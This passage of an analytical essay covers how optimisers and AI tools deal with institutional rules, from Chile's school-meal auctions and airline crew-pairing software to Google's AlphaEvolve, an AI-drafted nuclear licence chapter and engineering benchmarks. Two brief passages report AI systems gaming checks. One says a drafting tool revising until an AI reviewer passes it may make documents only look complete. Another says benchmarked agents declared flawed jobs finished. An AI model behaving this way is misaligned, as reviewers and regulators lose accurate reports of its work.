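where xⱼ is 1 if the board accepts bid j and 0 if it doesn't, cⱼ is the cost of the bid, and mⱼ is a multiplier that favours firms with better performance ratings. Other constraints limited how many districts each firm could win and, optionally, how many firms worked in each region.

The model did not need the firms' names. Each bid consisted of district codes, 168 prices for different meals and levels of demand, and a discount for extra demand. A notary kept the list that matched firms to their codes, so the evaluators didn't know whose bids they were comparing. A restricted system could have solved this problem in its original form.

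It could be solved that way because officials had first changed the auction. Before 1997, each firm proposed its own menu and the board graded the proposals subjectively, so firms could pressure officials. Under the new system, the board's nutritionists specified every meal, including the calories and how often meat or fish had to be served. Officials checked each firm's finances, legal position and management, and decided how many districts it could handle. They also gave each firm a performance rating, which it could appeal. Much of the judgement once used to compare proposals was now used to set the terms before bidding.

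A commission still decided the award. Epstein and colleagues solved the model for 704 scenarios, with different menus, levels of demand and optional rules, to show the commission what each choice would cost. In the 1999 auction, the commission learned that firms with ratings 40 per cent better on average would cost only 4 per cent more, and it chose to pay the extra. Legal deadlines left one week for the whole analysis.

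Epstein and colleagues estimate that the new process saved about $40 million a year. The average price of a meal rose by only 0.76 per cent between the 1995 and 1999 auctions, although they would have expected the better food, equipment and working conditions to add at least 22 per cent. They built the system themselves, and their estimate of the savings depends on that expected increase.

Epstein and colleagues also tried to separate the benefit of the calculation from that of the new rules. In 1997, the commission used the model but the firms didn't know about it, so they bid as before. By 2000 the firms knew, and comparing the two auctions suggests that the change in their bidding was worth $23 million. The researchers therefore credit about 60 per cent of the savings to the firms' behaviour and 40 per cent to the model. The two effects aren't fully separable, since the board could hardly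 have compared thousands of package bids without a computer.

A more powerful solver would have added almost no value. On a Pentium III computer, the model took three minutes on average for auctions with up to 12,000 bids. Epstein and colleagues needed answers within 0.01 per cent of the best possible. They valued 1 per cent at about $2 million, so the remaining error was worth at most about $20,000.

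Designing the auction well offered larger gains. By 2011, Chile was buying half a billion dollars' worth of school meals a year. In *The Design of Combinatorial Auctions for Procurement*, Olivares, Weintraub and colleagues (2011) used the bids to study firms' costs and strategic behaviour, to judge which packages a government should let firms bid on and how to keep enough suppliers competing. The answers depend on how firms will respond to a new rule, which a system without a model of people is unlikely to predict well.

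## Systems in use: optimisers kept apart from the rules, and tools that read them

Chile's school assistance board could leave institutions out of its optimisation model because officials settled the terms before each auction. This is harder for airlines because their rules on crews' working hours come from governments, unions and the airlines themselves, and some change too often to be settled just once. Since the 1990s, many airlines have therefore kept the rules in one program and the optimiser in another.

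### Crew pairings

An airline usually plans its crews after it has fixed the timetable and assigned aircraft to the flights. Planners first build pairings, then assign individual crew members to them. *Airline Crew Pairing Optimization Framework for Large Networks with Multiple Crew Bases* (Aggarwal, Saxena and colleagues, 2020) defines a pairing as a sequence of flights that one crew can legally work, beginning and ending at the crew's home airport. A pairing consists of one or more duties, or working days, with overnight rests between them. Sometimes a crew has to travel as passengers to reach its next flight, which takes up seats while the airline pays the crew's wages.

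Crews are an airline's second-largest cost after fuel, so planners look for the cheapest set of pairings that covers every flight. The model is almost the same as the one for Chile's school meals, with flights instead of districts and pairings instead of bids. In Chile the catering firms submitted the bids, but an airline's program has to construct the pairings itself. For one American network with more than 4,200 flights and 15 crew bases, Aggarwal and colleagues put the number of possible pairings at over a billion.

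Each pairing has to satisfy hundreds of constraints. Some would hold under any government, since a crew that lands in Oslo can't start its next flight from Bergen. Others are set by particular institutions. Aviation authorities limit the length of a duty, for example, and an airline may forbid overnight rests in the crew's home city.

### One query to a rule evaluator

Mutlu, Birbil and colleagues point out in *High Level Rule Modeling Language for Airline Crew Pairing* that if programmers wrote all these rules into the optimiser, they would have to edit its source code every time an airline changed one of its own rules or tried out an alternative, which airlines keep doing.

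Carmen Systems, a Swedish company that later became part of Jeppesen, sold a different arrangement. Airline staff write the rules in a special language called Carmen Rave (short for "rule and value evaluator"), and the software turns them into functions that the optimiser can call. The optimiser sends a proposed pairing, and Rave returns whether the pairing is legal and what it costs.

Dag Wedelin, who devised one of the optimiser's main algorithms, shows a sample rule in a set of slides, *Large scale airline optimization*. Its working part is a single line:

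%duty% <= 9:00

Suppose the optimiser proposes a one-day pairing in which the crew reports at 06:00 and finishes at 14:40. Rave calculates a duty of 8 hours 40 minutes, which is within the limit, and returns "legal" with a cost. The optimiser then replaces the last flight with a later one, so the crew finishes at 15:20. The duty is now 9 hours 20 minutes, and Rave returns "illegal" without a reason. If the union later negotiates a limit of eight and a half hours, a planner changes one number in the rule, and the original pairing becomes illegal too, without any change to the optimiser.

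A planner could give the optimiser a fixed limit like this as a plain value. Rave is more useful for rules whose effect depends on the pairing itself. In *Railway Crew Pairing Optimization*, Bengtsson, Galia and colleagues describe several such rules from Deutsche Bahn, the German national railway, which uses the same software. A duty with at least six hours of work must include 30 minutes of rest, and one with at least nine hours must include 45. A night away from home must last at least five hours, but if it lasts less than nine, the crew's work over the whole pairing can't exceed ten hours. The optimiser can produce pairings that meet these rules without any information about German labour law.

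### The rules at Scandinavian Airlines

INFORMS's *Problem Solving in Airline Operations* (2005) describes how Scandinavian Airlines (SAS) used Rave. SAS had 1,700 pilots and 4,800 flight attendants, who were based in Denmark, Norway and Sweden, each with its own national regulations, and belonged to several unions with different agreements. In 1999 the airline decided to keep a single set of rules for all its crew systems, regardless of supplier. From early 2002, Rave controlled all of these systems, including the one that tracks crews in real time.

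SAS cut the cost of operating and maintaining the crew-legality part of its systems by more than 40 per cent. Its staff could implement a changed rule in hours and a new agreement in days, instead of weeks or months. Airlines that use Rave estimate that describing their rules accurately saves them an average of 2 per cent of crew costs on top of what the optimiser saves, and some estimate as much as 5 per cent. For an airline the size of SAS, a 1 per cent saving was worth about $5 million a year.

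This is the vendor's own account, and the 2 per cent is an average of customers' guesses. The customer list is better evidence that the arrangement works. By 2005 it included three railways and 20 airlines, five of them among the world's ten largest. Airlines choose between optimisers on fractions of a percentage point, because 1 per cent can be worth $30 million a year to a big carrier. If the customers' guesses are even roughly right, they gained more from describing the rules better than they would have from switching to a slightly better solver.

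Planners who use Rave still have to find out what the rules are. The INFORMS article explains that a 200-page specification of an airline's planning problem usually doesn't exist and would need constant revision if it did. Planners write down a version of the rules, look at the schedules that result, correct the rules and try again. Finding constraints also took up most of the Westinghouse schedulers' time, but Rave stores the constraints that planners find, so they don't have to start again with each new schedule.

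### What a yes-or-no answer costs the optimiser

Separation makes the optimiser's job harder. With a billion possible pairings, no program can list them all and choose the best, so most crew optimisers use a method called column generation. (Each pairing is a column in the table of numbers that defines the problem.) The program starts with a small collection of pairings and finds the cheapest way to cover the flights with those. This also produces a price π for each flight, which measures roughly how much the total cost would fall if nobody had to cover that flight. A new pairing is worth adding if its cost, c, is less than the flights in it are currently worth:

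c − Σ π < 0

Suppose three flights have prices of $4,000, $3,000 and $5,000. A new pairing that covers the first and third costs $8,000, which is $1,000 less than their combined price, so the program adds it and solves the problem again. The program stops when it can find no pairing that costs less than the combined prices of its flights.

The hard part is finding such pairings quickly. Programs usually treat this as a search for the shortest route through a network whose links are flights and connections. The length of a link is its cost minus the flight's price. The search is fast because it discards most routes before completing them. Say two partial routes reach Oslo at the same time. One has cost $2,000 and used five hours of the crew's day, and the other has cost $2,200 and used six. If only cost and hours matter, the second route can never turn out better, so the program can drop it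 along with its thousands of possible continuations.

An optimiser that receives only yes or no can't do this safely. Rave would return "legal" for both partial routes, and the optimiser couldn't tell whether some rule might allow only the more expensive one to continue. Hjorring and Hansen, in *Column Generation with a Rule Modelling Language for Airline Crew Pairing*, developed a way round this. They build the network out of whole duties instead of single flights, so every rule about a single day is satisfied before the search begins. The program lists routes through this network from the cheapest upwards and sends each one to the rule evaluator, which rejects those that break a rule spanning several days. This works well as long as most of the cheap routes are legal.

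Trains on the German railway stop far more often than aircraft, and this created so many legal duties (permitted days of work) that Bengtsson and colleagues couldn't build their network of possible crew routes from them. They built it from stretches of work on a single train instead, so the network no longer reflected the limits on a day's work. In a test with 1,361 legs (pieces of a train's journey between possible crew changes), the search often gave up after finding 10,000 routes, all of them illegal.

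To address this, they gave the optimiser slightly more information. It kept running totals, such as the hours worked so far, and could discard any route that was both more expensive and higher on every total than another. With this and some other improvements, the software planned nearly 7,000 daily legs in less than a day on an ordinary computer. The developers report savings of 10 to 15 per cent over manual planning on large problems from several railways.

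So the separation at Deutsche Bahn was incomplete. The full rules stayed in Rave, but the optimiser had to treat working hours as a sum and more hours as worse. *Constraint Programming Based Column Generation for Crew Assignment* goes further in building rules into the optimiser. It argues that the usual route-finding method can't fully handle the complex regulations common at European airlines, and restates the search as a constraint satisfaction problem, a more general format that can express more of the rules directly. Wedelin calls rule modelling versus optimisation the "main design conflict" in crew scheduling. He advises separating them, but concedes that newer methods, in which the optimiser guides the construction of pairings, are hard to combine with a separate rule system.

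A domain-restricted system would have to trade speed against secrecy. A solver that is told only whether each proposal is legal learns the least about the institution, but may spend most of its search on illegal proposals. One that receives running totals works much better, but could probably infer that it is scheduling workers who get tired. That seems harmless enough for train crews. Developers who wanted to hide more would have to accept a slower solver or run it on much more hardware.

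### Rules that planners break

Bengtsson and colleagues found that railway planners working by hand also break rules when experience and "common sense" suggest it. Many railway rules mean something like "don't do this unless you have to". An experienced planner knows when that is, but a program needs that judgement expressed as a number.

The developers therefore turned these rules into penalties. The optimiser minimises

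Σ cⱼ × xⱼ + Σ kₛ × yₛ

where cⱼ is the cost of pairing j, xⱼ is 1 if the schedule uses it and 0 if it doesn't, yₛ is the amount by which the schedule exceeds soft limit s, and kₛ is the penalty per unit. Other penalties go into the cost of each pairing. At Deutsche Bahn, these discourage working less than about two hours on a train, changing crews near the start or end of a journey, and making the duty after a night away longer than the one before it.

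Setting a penalty takes judgement, often about something nobody has had to quantify before. If the penalty for a short spell on a train is €200, the optimiser will schedule the short spell whenever avoiding it would cost more than €200. A human planner might have made the same choice for years without putting a figure on it, and two planners' choices might have implied quite different figures.

This software enforces even the strict limits on the schedule as a whole, such as the amount of work each crew base can take, through very large penalties. Bengtsson and colleagues explain that a schedule with a violation is far more useful than no schedule, and that the violation often points to a mistake in the input data. The same approach would have helped with the contradictions in New Zealand's building code.

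Deutsche Bahn's rules and costs came to about 100 separate rules in some 30,000 lines of Rave code, and the labour agreements changed from year to year. The developers thought an optimiser with all this built in would have had little chance of commercial success. Keeping the rules separate makes the optimiser developers' work easier, but the rule code still has to come from people who know the railway.

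### Scheduling Google's data centres

Some valuable scheduling problems need far less description. Google uses a system called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. According to *Container-based Cluster Orchestration Systems* (2018), Borg first finds the machines that meet a job's requirements and then chooses one of them. A run of poor choices leaves some resources unusable. For instance, a machine whose memory is full can't take another job, even if half its processors are idle.

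In 2025 Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses Gemini language models to write programs and then improve them. Automated tests score each program, and the better ones become starting points for the next round. Google's researchers used an early version to look for a better way of making Borg's second choice. The result was a short formula. If c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory, then

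score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg favours the machine with the highest score.

Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. Machine A has 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Machine B has 4 cores and 64 gigabytes free, so m is only 0.125 and the score is −4.875. The job goes to A, which has the higher score and would keep the same ratio of free cores to free memory. On B, the job would leave 2 cores and 56 gigabytes free, and much of that memory would be unusable once another job took the cores.

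Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reported that the formula had been in use for over a year and recovered, on average, 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. In a fleet of a million machines, that would be like freeing up 7,000. Google Cloud has since repeated the figure.

The formula is highly abstract, containing only two ratios and no regulation, budget or organisation. Google still supplied much information about itself, but in forms that needed no explanation. Borg had already excluded the machines that couldn't run the job. The researchers scored each candidate formula in a simulator using records of Google's own workloads, so a company with different workloads might need a different formula. Somebody had also made the business decision about which jobs take priority over others.

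The case shows that a problem worth a great deal of money can be stated without referring to institutions. But Gemini is a general-purpose model, so the case doesn't show that a system trained only on engineering would have solved the problem. Such a system probably could have, since the task was to write a few lines of arithmetic and the simulator evaluated the results.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a follow-up a year later, gives no new figure for Borg but lists many other uses. One is in electricity grids, where operators must set generators' output so that supply meets demand within the network's physical limits. AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that Google had trained for this, raising the rate at which it found workable solutions from 14 per cent to over 88 per cent. AlphaEvolve also cut unnecessary writing to storage in one of Google's main databases by 20 per cent.

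FM Logistic improved the efficiency of its routes by 10.4 per cent, saving more than 15,000 kilometres a year. If the percentage refers to distance, those routes total only about 145,000 kilometres a year, presumably a small part of the company's business.

All of these problems came with a way to score an answer automatically. AlphaEvolve became generally available in July 2026, and Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available* that customers have to supply a baseline algorithm and define for themselves how to score the alternatives.

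Formulating a problem for an optimiser can take from hours to months. Google DeepMind set up most of its original experiments on some 50 open mathematical problems within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery, found that experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring would lead to valid solutions. Stating a mathematical problem doesn't require consulting a regulator, so those months went into formulation alone. Some of the difficulty of handing work to a solver would apparently remain without any regulations.

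### Converting a safety analysis into a licence application

Some tasks, at the other extreme, consist almost entirely of institutional text. In the United States, the Department of Energy can authorise a company to build a demonstration reactor, but a commercial one needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the two agencies require different documents. In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced a test in which Gordian, an AI tool made by the company Everstar, converted the department's type of document into the NRC's. In one day it turned a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into 208 pages of an NRC licence application, which would normally take a team four to six weeks.

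Both documents describe the same reactor, and only the intended agency differs. A domain-restricted system might have done many of the calculations in the original analysis, but it could hardly have begun converting that analysis for the other agency.

According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), Gordian's 208 pages were a single chapter of the application, and the tool also had a lot of human help. It drew on safety documents that experts had written, and had access to federal regulations and the NRC's document database. Experts also wrote "skill modules", which set out how the regulations apply, what each section must contain and how the tool should check its own work. The headline speed figure seems to leave out this preparation, as with ARCHER, whose programs start from experts' interpretations of the rules.

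The expert who reviewed the chapter judged it to be what one would expect of a first draft, or "Revision 0". Some of the gaps came from the source documents, which were themselves preliminary, and the tool was good at pointing out what was missing. It was less good at distinguishing a safety limit from an operating range. For example, if a component normally runs at up to 700 degrees and must never exceed 900, an application that gave 700 as the safety limit would commit the operator to never exceeding 700.

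Jackson Harter, a scientist at the government's Idaho National Laboratory, uses AI to draft safety and regulatory documents. He told the Wyoming newspaper Cowboy State Daily that it gets him "between 70 and 90%" of the way, but that the expert still has to examine its output and is ultimately responsible for it (*Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?*, 2026). If a chapter takes 25 working days by hand and the tool does 80 per cent of the work in one day, the remaining 20 per cent still takes five days, so the whole job takes six, about a quarter of the original time. That would be a large saving, though much smaller than the comparison between one day and several weeks suggests. The estimate also assumes that checking the tool's 80 per cent takes no time.

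The same newspaper article describes a project at the University of Wyoming that would suit a restricted system much better. Researchers there plan to have a language model run established simulation programs, pass data between them and catch common errors, to predict how heat moves through nuclear fuel. They don't want it to invent methods or make decisions. The researchers hope their results will speed up licensing, but fuel conducts heat the same way whichever agency regulates it, so the model wouldn't need any information about licensing.

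Tools like Gordian also revive Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about independent audit. The Department of Energy's team plans to add a second AI agent that checks each draft against NRC guidance before submission. This should catch real omissions. But if the drafting tool keeps revising until the draft passes the check, some revisions may only make the document look complete, and NRC staff would then learn less from how good an application looks.

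### What stays with the regulator

The NRC also uses AI for its own work, mainly through an internal chatbot called SimplifAI. The chatbot launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and uses the agency's documents to answer questions, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). Its developers included the NRC's mission and principles of good regulation in the instructions that accompany every question. In March 2026, most of the agency's other uses of AI were still pilots.

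NRC's *How We Are Using AI*, the agency's public inventory, rules out substituting AI for professional judgement or legal interpretation. The agency also expects its SimplifAI chatbot to preserve institutional knowledge as employees leave. Doing both may be hard, because the employees who leave are often the ones best able to judge the chatbot's answers. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people. For now, staff review everything the tools produce, according to an NRC official quoted in FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI*.

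The NRC still decides whether to grant a licence, however good the drafts become. Later in 2026, it issued a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse test data and analyses from reactors built under Department of Energy and military programmes. Some of the nearly 140 public comments raised concerns that this would weaken the NRC's reviews. The NRC replied that it delegates none of its functions to the other agencies and will still review each application independently, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Applicants still have to show how the earlier results meet the NRC's requirements, but the rule may spare them some of the duplicated work that Gordian was built to speed up.

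## Tests of AI systems on self-contained and document-based engineering tasks

Google's scheduling formula required almost no information about institutions, while the reactor licence application consisted almost entirely of such information. But each is a single case that its owner chose to publicise. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems, cover many more tasks. In some, the prompt contains the whole problem, while in others an AI agent has to do the job using a folder of project files that includes drawings, codes and letters.

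Reported scores are much higher on self-contained engineering tasks than on document-based ones. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, note that the best agent improves on the starting solution in 97.9 per cent of the tasks in one self-contained benchmark, and that leading models score above 80 per cent on the middle level of another. On their own benchmark, Physical-Engineering's Last Exam (PLE), where the agent works from project files, the best score was 50.6 per cent. These figures don't show that AI can do engineering well once the institutions are removed from the task.

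### Problems that fit in the prompt

The 80 per cent figure comes from *EngiBench* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which sorts 1,760 engineering problems into three levels. A Level 1 problem needs one formula, and a Level 2 problem takes several steps but has a single right answer. Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended problems from mathematical modelling competitions.

One of their Level 2 examples asks whether a drone's battery can support a 6-kilometre trip at 30 kilometres per hour. The drone uses 180 watts on the flat second half and 20 per cent more on the uphill first half. Each half takes a tenth of an hour, so the trip needs

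216 × 0.1 + 180 × 0.1 = 39.6 watt-hours

The battery holds 8 amp-hours at 11.1 volts, or 88.8 watt-hours, which is more than enough. The question does not cover permission to fly over the houses on the way, which a real delivery might also need.

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from early 2025, solved more than 80 per cent of the Level 2 problems. On Level 3, the best models approached a score of 7.0, while human experts marked on the same criteria scored 8.74. The models therefore did worse than the experts when they had to decide for themselves what to assume and what to optimise, even though they were given the whole problem.

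The 97.9 per cent figure refers to *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), which collected 47 optimisation tasks, such as making a steel tower lighter, charging a battery faster without damaging it and setting stock levels for a supply network. Three are textbook job-shop scheduling tasks, with up to 100 jobs on 20 machines and all the constraints already identified. The agent gets a description, a working solution and a program that checks whether a revised solution is allowed and scores it. In the main experiment, it had 100 attempts to improve the solution. The agent uses the program much as an airline's optimiser uses a rule evaluator.

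Chi and colleagues accepted a task only if an agent could read its full specification without outside resources. A domain-restricted system needs tasks of this kind, but because the benchmark includes only such tasks, it can't show how common they are in real work.

Improving on the starting solution is also a low bar. In one task, the agent writes a program that controls the computing load, cooling and battery of a data centre. The starting program does almost nothing and scores zero. If Δc and Δw are the fractional cuts in carbon emissions and water use, and the controller completes all its computing jobs on time, the score in each scenario is

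100 × √(0.85 × Δc + 0.15 × Δw)

A controller that cut carbon by 1 per cent and saved no water would score about 9, which counts as a win. The 97.9 per cent means that one agent won on 46 of the 47 tasks. Chi and colleagues also found that GLM-5 and GPT-OSS-120B beat the starting solutions most reliably, but GPT-5.4 found the best solutions overall, narrowly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6.

### Working from a project folder

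PLE has 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. The tasks come with 61 files on average, and one has 207. The files include drawings, equipment schedules, test reports, cost estimates, building codes, minutes and e-mails, along with some superseded versions and irrelevant sheets. The agent has to work out which document governs before it can calculate anything. It then produces the files an engineer would send out, such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a 3D model.

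In one task, an engineer writes that a colleague wants the Phase 3 cost estimate sent to the surety broker, but that Section 2 needs checking against the plans first. (A surety bond is a third party's guarantee to pay if the work isn't finished, so its size depends on what the work would cost.) The agent has to write a memo to someone called Callaway, ready for the engineer to sign, with a corrected subtotal for Section 2, a table of every changed quantity or price with the drawing sheet it came from, and a revised, rounded bond figure.

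The agent corrects the estimate by comparing it with three drainage sheets from a nine-sheet set of plans and with a report on water levels in the pipes, then applying the pricing rules it was given. For example, if the estimate lists 400 feet of pipe at $120 a foot and the drawings show 460 feet, that line goes up by $7,200. After all the corrections, the subtotal should be $1,303,717.70.

Much of this work is multiplying quantities by prices. The pipe lengths are physical facts, although somebody has to read them off a drawing. The pricing and the rounding of the bond depend on rules, and the signature depends on authority. A restricted system could do the multiplication, and perhaps the measuring, if someone else told it which drawings to use and what to do with the total.

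Practising engineers wrote this task and 43 others from start to finish. An AI model grades the results against weighted yes-or-no criteria, with an average of 21 per task. In the bond task, the correct subtotal has a weight of 10 and a point of presentation has a weight of 1, so an agent that wrote a well-judged letter with the wrong subtotal would score badly.

The other 41 tasks began as briefs from engineers. AI agents then assembled the project files and wrote the grading program, and human experts checked the result and often made it harder. These tasks mostly ask for a design that is both compliant and cheap. For all but four of them, each item in the design receives a score of

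s = 0.4 × p + 0.6 × G × O

where p is the share of constraints it meets, G is 1 if it meets every hard constraint and 0 otherwise, and O measures how far it improves on a simple compliant design. Hard constraints concern safety and feasibility, and soft ones concern documentation and conventions.

Suppose the simple design costs $120,000, the agent's design costs $90,000, and no compliant design can cost less than $80,000. The grader divides this lower bound by each design's cost, which gives 0.667 for the simple design and 0.889 for the agent's. The agent's design closes two-thirds of the gap between 0.667 and 1, so O is 0.67. It scores 0.80 if it meets every constraint, but 0.38 if it misses one of 20 hard constraints, however little it costs. The simple design would score 0.40.

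Han and colleagues tested 14 models, most of them in seven harnesses (programs that run a model and give it tools). The agents had no internet access and up to six hours for each attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored highest, at 50.6 per cent, averaging 63 minutes and $17.18 per task. GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3 per cent at about half the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on two tasks in every run and above 90 per cent on seven.

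Because of how the tasks are scored, 50.6 per cent doesn't mean that the agent completed half of them. An agent that produced safe, legal but unimaginative designs for the optimisation tasks would get 40 per cent on them. An agent could also get most of the marks for a memo that no engineer would sign because it specified the wrong pipe.

### Other reasons for the lower scores

PLE differs from the self-contained benchmarks in many ways besides its institutional content. Its tasks are far longer: Claude Opus 5.5 processed an average of 27 million tokens (fragments of words) per task, whereas the drone question takes a few lines of arithmetic. The agent also has to handle CAD files, scanned sheets and spreadsheets, and misreading a drawing leads to a wrong answer whether or not the task involves a regulator.

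Llama 4 Maverick was tested on both EngiBench and PLE. Zhou and colleagues found that it did fairly well on their structured problems. On PLE it scored no higher than 0.7 per cent in any harness. That is a very large drop, but a model that is poor at using tools for an hour would presumably do just as badly on a long task that involved no institutions.

PLE is also hard by design. For the 41 tasks that AI helped to build, an agent running Claude Opus 5 attempted each draft, usually three times. If the average score was too high, the agent building the task examined how the attempts had succeeded and redesigned the task. Low scores on these tasks partly result from that selection. A similar procedure could have produced a version of EngiBench on which every model scored 50 per cent.

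The best evidence that institutional material does not make tasks harder for AI systems comes from PLE. The tasks that engineers wrote themselves contain a lot of this material, such as replies to plan reviewers, close-out letters and positions on costs. More than a fifth of their files are letters, e-mails and other text. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 53.1 per cent on these tasks and 48.0 per cent on those that mostly ask for optimised designs. Scores were higher on the engineer-written tasks in all seven harnesses, by 1.2 to 6.5 points. Civil engineering, which depends heavily on local rules and public agencies, had the highest score of the four disciplines, at 69.9 per cent.

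This comparison is also imperfect, because the two sets of tasks are scored differently and the optimisation tasks took the agent three times as long. The optimisation tasks also involve many codes and standards. Still, the tasks made up of letters and reviews score no lower than the optimisation tasks, which suggests that letters and reviews are not the main obstacle.

Han and colleagues report that the best agent's designs for the optimisation tasks met 91 per cent of their constraints on average, but only 41.3 per cent of the items met every hard constraint. Small failure rates add up when a design has to meet every constraint. If an item has nine hard constraints and the agent has a 91 per cent chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all nine only 43 per cent of the time.

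The hard constraints include both code requirements and physical limits, and the paper doesn't break down the failures by type. A cable might be too thin because the agent overlooked a clause or because it miscalculated the current. The agent met 91 per cent of the constraints, which suggests that it usually knew what was required. It seems to have had more trouble meeting all of them at once while cutting the cost, which would also be hard in an abstract version of the task.

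One of the benchmark's examples is difficult but depends little on particular regulations or organisations. The agent receives a three-dimensional model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets and has to run cable trays, power lines, cooling pipes and sprinklers through the ceiling space. The routes must serve every row without any collisions, and they should be short. A single hard clash reduces the score to zero. The codes set clearance distances, which could be given to the agent as numbers.

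This is rather discouraging for restricted systems. They would give up the letters and reviews, on which general-purpose agents already do slightly better, and keep the optimised design work, on which those agents do worse. A system that concentrated on engineering might be much better at design work, but PLE provides no evidence about this because it tested only general-purpose models.

### Low scores without a regulator

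*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests AI systems on 1,301 tasks in 26 professional engineering programs. The tasks include drawing parts, simulating stresses and laying out circuit boards. The instructions state the requirements, and the benchmark checks the finished files automatically. Experts drew the tasks from user guides, textbooks and software forums, so hardly any should depend on a particular client or public agency.

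On a sample of 306 tasks, the best of seven models, Claude Opus 5, scored only 44.7 out of 100. Its best score on PLE was 42.6 per cent. The scales aren't equivalent, so the closeness of the two numbers is a coincidence, but the first score shows that a benchmark can be very hard for a leading model even when it doesn't include a folder of correspondence.

Many of the failures had ordinary technical causes. Agents that worked through a mouse and screen often ran out of turns. The two strongest models mostly failed by declaring a job finished when it contained an error. GPT-5.6 Sol, the runner-up, declared a part finished when there was still material in a hole that should have been clear. In one case, a drawing lost its scale when the agent imported it into another program, and the agent never recovered.

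### Experiments that change fewer things

EngiWorld also contains the closest thing to a controlled comparison. For each of four design problems, Gao and colleagues gave all seven models two versions of a task to design the same object. One of the objects was a plastic mount for a circuit board with two heaters, used to calibrate thermal cameras. The mount needed clear openings above the heaters and access to the connectors.

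In the first version of the task, the agent had to use four named programs in a fixed order and deliver 18 files, including reports, a rendered image and a log of the tools it had used. In the second, it could use any software and had to deliver only a 3D model of the finished assembly. All 28 attempts at the first version failed, while 13 of 28 at the second succeeded.

Some failures were unrelated to the design. In the prescribed version of the camera mount task, Gemini 3.7 Flash submitted a 478-byte tool log when the minimum was 500 bytes, and the checker rejected the work without evaluating the geometry. In the free version, the same model produced a valid mount in 41 turns.

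A minimum log size is much like an institution's own rule, because it exists only by someone's decision and the mount would work just as well without it. The result therefore shows that procedural requirements can make an AI system fail a job even when it is capable of the design. But the researchers invented these requirements, and the free version removed the compulsory programs, the transfer of files between them and the paperwork all at once. Transferring files is a technical problem, and it caused some of the failures. The sample is also small, and six of the 13 successes came from a single design.

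To test the effect of abstraction, Zhou and colleagues rewrote EngiBench's Level 1 and Level 2 problems in several ways. One version added the relevant formulas and constants, and another reduced each problem to its mathematics. The drone question, for instance, would become an arithmetic problem about two rates, two durations and a total. On Level 2, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gained 16.6 percentage points from the added knowledge and another 15.5 from the mathematical form. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models tested, gained only 2.4 and 2.5 points.

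A strong model therefore gained little from having someone else do the abstraction, at least for short textbook problems. However, the researchers removed references to drones and batteries, which a restricted system would already have information about, rather than references to counties and brokers.

Another experiment reduced the guidance in prompts from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of office work from 44 occupations, in which professionals compare an AI system's work with a human expert's without being told which is which. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, shortened the prompts to an average of 42 per cent of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse. It had particular trouble working out the context that the full prompts had supplied.

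The researchers mostly cut directions, such as where to find a figure in the attached files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result, and did not set out to remove facts about the client or the rules. The experiment is therefore better evidence about finding constraints than about institutions. The same information is less useful to an AI system that has to look for it, as it was to the schedulers at Westinghouse. GPT-5 is now an old model, and the size of the effect may be very different in newer ones.

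People show a similar effect. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared how long outside contractors and regular maintainers took to resolve five real issues in METR's own software. The contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long.

The paper uses "context" for the missing information, which experienced employees use but which isn't in the task description and which most outside experts lack. Its example is a maintainer who guesses the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, finds it quickly because they know the code, and chooses between a quick patch and a thorough repair based on the organisation's priorities. Only the knowledge of priorities is clearly institutional, while the rest is technical knowledge of one codebase, much like knowing that a particular crane stops working in moderate wind.

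Skill could also explain part of the difference. The maintainers may have been better programmers than the professionals METR usually hires to time its tasks, and METR (2026) acknowledges that top engineers would be faster than those professionals. Five issues are too few to show how much each cause contributed to a factor of 5 to 18, but the difference is still a reason to be cautious about results from self-contained tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to compare its scores with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do, not with the work of someone who already knows the project.

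### The same task with and without its institutions

None of these studies runs the same task with and without its institutional specifics while keeping everything else fixed. The surety-bond task would be a good place to start. Researchers could prepare four versions of it:

| | Pricing rules and rounding convention in the project files | Rules already converted into plain numbers and formulas |
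|---|---|---|
| Pipe lengths on the drawings | The original task | Institutions removed, drawings kept |
| Pipe lengths in a clean table | Drawings removed, institutions kept | A fully abstract formulation |

Every version should have about the same number of files and give the same marks for the corrected subtotal. If scores rose mainly from left to right, the agents' difficulty would be with the institutions. If they rose mainly from top to bottom, the difficulty would be with reading drawings, and a restricted system would have it too. The fully abstract version would probably be easy for any current model, since it is just a column of multiplications, but someone would have to read the drawings and the pricing rules to write it.

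PLE's optimisation tasks would allow a finer test because they require the agent to list each requirement it applied, with the clause and the value, and the grader checks the list. Researchers could report the score for this list separately from the score for the design's quality, which would show how often an agent finds the right constraints but fails to meet them. Han and colleagues plan to release 29 of the tasks with their graders, so other researchers could do this without building their own benchmark.

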